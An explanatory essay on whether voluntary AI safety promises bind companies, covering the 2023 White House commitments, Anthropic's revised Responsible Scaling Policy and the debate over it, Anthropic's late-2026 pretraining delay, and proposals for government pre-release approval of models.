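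Another drawback of relying on companies' own websites is that companies can edit them. In March 2025 Anthropic removed the July 2023 commitments from its site, then said it still stood by them. The removal didn't break the agreement, which doesn't require companies to keep the text online, and it came too late to affect Anthropic's score. But Wang and colleagues had already complained that companies often retire old documents or bury them several layers deep, which makes it harder to hold the companies to what they said.

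## Does he think a voluntary promise means anything?

In July 2023 Mowshowitz thought a voluntary agreement was almost always the best way to solve a collective action problem, provided everyone involved joined and the agreement had "the proper teeth". Safety testing can become a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but anyone who holds back alone loses.

Companies A and B share a market worth 100. Each can test its next model for three months or rush it out. If both make the same choice, each gets 50, but if only one rushes, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Each rushed release also risks an accident that would turn the public against AI, and that risk costs each company 15 on average.

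| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 15, B gets 55 |
| A rushes | A gets 55, B gets 15 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

Whatever B does, A gains 5 by rushing, and B is in the same position. So both rush and get 20 each, although each would get 50 if both tested. A bare promise to test doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty of more than 5 for breaking it makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies should want that penalty because it raises each one's payoff from 20 to 50, which is why a voluntary agreement can work.

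The July 2023 commitments included no penalty for breaking them, and Mowshowitz said at the time that the testing promise lacked enforcement. But he valued the agreement because it showed everyone's support and made it easier to turn voluntary practices into legal duties later.

He also doubted a Bloomberg headline's suggestion that the White House had forced the companies into the deal. He guessed that most of them, with the possible exception of Meta, wanted it, especially if they all acted together, because then none would fall behind its competitors. A company could also point to the agreement if investors asked why it was spending time on safety.

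If he was right, the missing penalty mattered less, because a company that would gladly test as long as its rivals did needs only some confidence that they will, and a joint public promise can provide that. Companies that would rush regardless still need a penalty. Both kinds will sign, though, and outsiders may not be able to tell them apart until the promise becomes hard to keep.

### Hanson's objection and the laws that followed

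Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, speculated that the agreement would discourage further action. Mowshowitz paraphrased him as saying that people had felt something had to be done, this was something, and now they had done it. Mowshowitz didn't think politics worked that way. He thought the objection reflected Hanson's own opinion that people felt a need to do something but didn't really need to act. He also pointed out that the White House was already drafting an executive order and had said it would pursue bipartisan legislation.

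His remark about Hanson's opinion doesn't answer the objection. An official who sincerely fears AI could still turn to other problems after a well-publicised agreement. The White House's plans were better evidence, and Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about their training, their protection of the weights and their red-teaming results. So within about three months, companies were legally required to report on parts of what they had promised in July, at least for the largest models. But officials were already drafting the order before the companies signed, so we can't conclude from it that the agreement helped, only that it didn't stop them.

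President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The promised federal legislation moved even more slowly, and in December 2026 Mowshowitz was discussing what such a law should contain. Hanson could cite that delay as support for his view, though a change of president explains the revocation more simply than complacency does.

California and New York went further with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, which require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz summarised Anthropic's account of the idea's origin in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of 1 April 2026. In that summary, he listed it as good news that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had got OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop their own frameworks, and that the two laws had then codified the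 idea.

That is the path from promise to law that he had predicted in 2023, but it began with the RSP, Anthropic's own policy on the safeguards it applies as its models grow more capable, rather than with the July 2023 commitments. So the best evidence for codification comes from one company going first rather than from the seven companies' joint agreement.

### Anthropic rewrites its own policy

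Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. It set capability levels with safeguards for each, and committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind. Version 3, from early 2026, dropped that commitment. Mowshowitz's April post about this change doesn't discuss the July 2023 commitments, but it addresses the same question of how far a promise can bind a company when nobody can enforce it in court.

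Version 2 already had an escape clause. If another developer had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since it would then add little to the risk. It would also have to admit how great the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3, as Mowshowitz read it, Anthropic was willing to cross such thresholds first unless its rivals explicitly committed to hold back.

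Mowshowitz held that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. Even if the RSP had always allowed revisions, he thought Anthropic's staff had led people to expect a much firmer commitment. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused him of not reading the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Mowshowitz found Habryka's reading more convincing.

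It also reminded him of an earlier disappointment. Many people, including Mowshowitz, had believed that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had made major life decisions based on that belief. Anthropic may never have strictly promised this, but he thought it must have known what people believed and had done nothing to correct them. By April 2026 he thought its models were clearly the frontier.

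He was still glad that Anthropic had announced the change openly. "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later," he wrote, and he thought it much better than quietly editing the policy just before a release. He suspected that the company had mostly been relying on its own judgment already. He thought Anthropic should face consequences for making a promise it was bound to break, even if breaking it was the right decision, but he did not argue that the company should pause merely because it had once said it would.

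Mowshowitz quoted several Anthropic employees who defended the new version. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, had pushed for it and had not worked there when the company made the original commitments. He argued that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely, and that a company that makes them anyway may choose badly and regret it, as Anthropic sometimes had. He preferred ambitious goals. He said broad political will to slow AI down might change this, but that without it, "overreaching" could do harm.

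Mowshowitz answered that goals do some good but put little pressure on a company that later decides to ignore them. Karnofsky had said that governments find it much easier to require what companies have already committed to doing. Mowshowitz had made this codification argument himself in 2023, and he argued that it was a reason to make commitments rather than abandon them.

They differed most over the public reaction. Karnofsky complained that people treated RSPs as hard commitments, and Mowshowitz took this to be part of Karnofsky's case for getting rid of them. Mowshowitz replied that the public's anger was "exactly the enforcement mechanism". No court would punish Anthropic for breaking the RSP, but angry customers, recruits and allies could. In the two-company example, their anger would be the penalty, and it would have to hurt the company more than rushing helped it, which evidently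 wasn't the case for Anthropic in early 2026.

One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out another weakness of anger as a penalty. Critics were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which in the reader's view laughed at the idea of safety. If critics punish only companies that break promises, it is safer for a company to make none. Mowshowitz's approach therefore works only if critics are at least as hard on companies that never promised anything.

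Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more than Karnofsky did. He thought version 3 was a substantial improvement, but said he had felt something like grief for the spirit of the original. He admitted that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, had shown poor judgment by making the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. But he also thought fixed thresholds had led Anthropic to work on the wrong things, and that the early versions never made clear what a "commitment" was. He expected the published risk reports and safety plans in version 3 to let outsiders judge whether the company's measures were any good, not just whether it had followed its own rules.

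Thomas was partly answering Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who suggested that Anthropic had used the RSP to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider stricter rules. This is close to Hanson's objection, except that here the company itself helps to relieve the pressure. Thomas said Anthropic had intended the opposite: it had hoped to show that commitments to pause could work, which would make them easier for governments to write into law. He acknowledged that this had failed, partly because the political will had changed and other companies had done too little. But setting precise thresholds years in advance had also proved extremely hard, and he saw some success in learning this from a voluntary policy before such thresholds became law.

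So SB 53 and RAISE are only a partial success at codifying voluntary commitments. The states adopted the idea that a company should have a safety framework, but not the original RSP's central idea that a company must stop if its safeguards fall behind.

When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected to the word. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy" instead. Mowshowitz rejected that too and said the right word was "intending". He didn't want to hear anyone at Anthropic say "committed" again unless the company really was committed.

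He said the new promises "don't matter zero, but they are not true commitment". He put more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later. His example was Anthropic's recent confrontation with the US Department of War, which had wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. This is a considerable retreat from his 2023 position, but not a complete reversal, because his original argument was about enforceable agreements that include all the parties. The RSP covered one company, and the only penalty for breaking it was other people's disapproval.

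### The undertaking and the delay

In the April post, Mowshowitz feared that Anthropic would now use its rivals' recklessness as an excuse to go ahead however great the risk. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period in an "importantly costly" way. He asked readers to remind him if he forgot, so his promise, much like the RSP, relied on outsiders for enforcement.

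On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage announcing this on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

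Anthropic made other sacrifices. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. According to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

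The reason for the delay counts against Mowshowitz's expectations. In April he understood Karnofsky to be saying that Anthropic shouldn't slow down merely because it couldn't stop someone from stealing its weights, and he worried that the company would underinvest in security without the threat of a forced stop. Seven months later Anthropic slowed down partly to protect its weights, though no rule required it to.

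However, the delay may have slowed progress by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported a median estimate from the group's model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. He thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic was delaying one training run while its other research continued. Lifland expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research.

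Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether the pause was real. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a new generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover would be so egregious that an insider would probably expose it. A third thought the transfer of researchers showed that Anthropic was giving up something of value. The transfer is the best evidence of a real sacrifice, because a company doesn't need to move 100 skilled people to disguise an ordinary gap between training runs.

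Even so, six weeks is short for an "extended" pause, and two or three days of lost progress would hardly be "importantly costly". The delay probably doesn't prove Mowshowitz wrong by his own test. It fits better with his view that companies are more reliable when they act now than when they promise to act later.

Mowshowitz responded to Amodei two days later in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei had written that Anthropic often gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agreed that it sometimes did the right thing even when that set it back in the near term, but said that at other times it didn't, and that circumstances sometimes forced its decision. He still considered its standards "woefully inadequate". In the opening of his next weekly update, *AI #197* (2026), he mentioned the steps Anthropic had taken on its own but didn't evaluate them.

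### Government approval as the alternative

If promises are weak, the government could instead decide which models companies may release. Mowshowitz considered this in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a May 2026 post. Prior restraint here means requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model. The White House had just stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Selected organisations were using it to strengthen their defences. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the government had the legal power to block wider access, but he thought Anthropic was wise to comply. The White House was also considering whether to review other new models before release.

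He thought an approval system could be good, and might soon be necessary, if it covered only the most advanced models of the leading companies and followed formal procedures that were hard to abuse. He expected officials to decide case by case instead, which gives well-connected companies an advantage, keeps others from planning, and makes corruption easier. He blamed this on opponents who had spent years attacking anyone who proposed even the groundwork for formal rules. He argued that a government can only act too early or too late on a technology that improves exponentially.

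He preferred to build on the tests run by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and had just added Google, Microsoft and xAI. He wanted the center to test every important new model, even if the government had no formal power to block one, and said such testing had not noticeably slowed releases. If a test revealed something alarming, officials could deal with it then. But the tests had so far carried no consequences, and he wondered whether a company could ever fail one.

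Jessica Tillipman, a government contracting specialist whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought the government might already have enough leverage. Companies that want federal contracts, especially for classified defence work, may have to accept testing even if no law requires it. That would come close to the voluntary agreement backed by enforcement that he had recommended in 2023. Another commentator doubted that losing federal business would deter companies much, since Anthropic had refused the government's terms and kept operating. Tillipman answered that the other companies had accepted them.

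In his November essay, Amodei, too, wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases, under a defined process that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supported the power but doubted that any process could avoid contested judgment calls while the science of measuring AI risk was so immature. Mowshowitz's preferred system has the same problem. Formal rules can settle who decides and what evidence they must consider, but if nobody can set a reliable threshold, officials will still have to use their discretion. Lifland thought relying on officials' discretion was better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

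Mowshowitz also worried that a weak federal law could undo what the states had achieved. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), he wrote that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. By the end of November, Amodei was calling for a federal law that would mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed. He also agreed that companies should remain liable for harm they cause, but thought liability alone would never give them enough reason to be careful.
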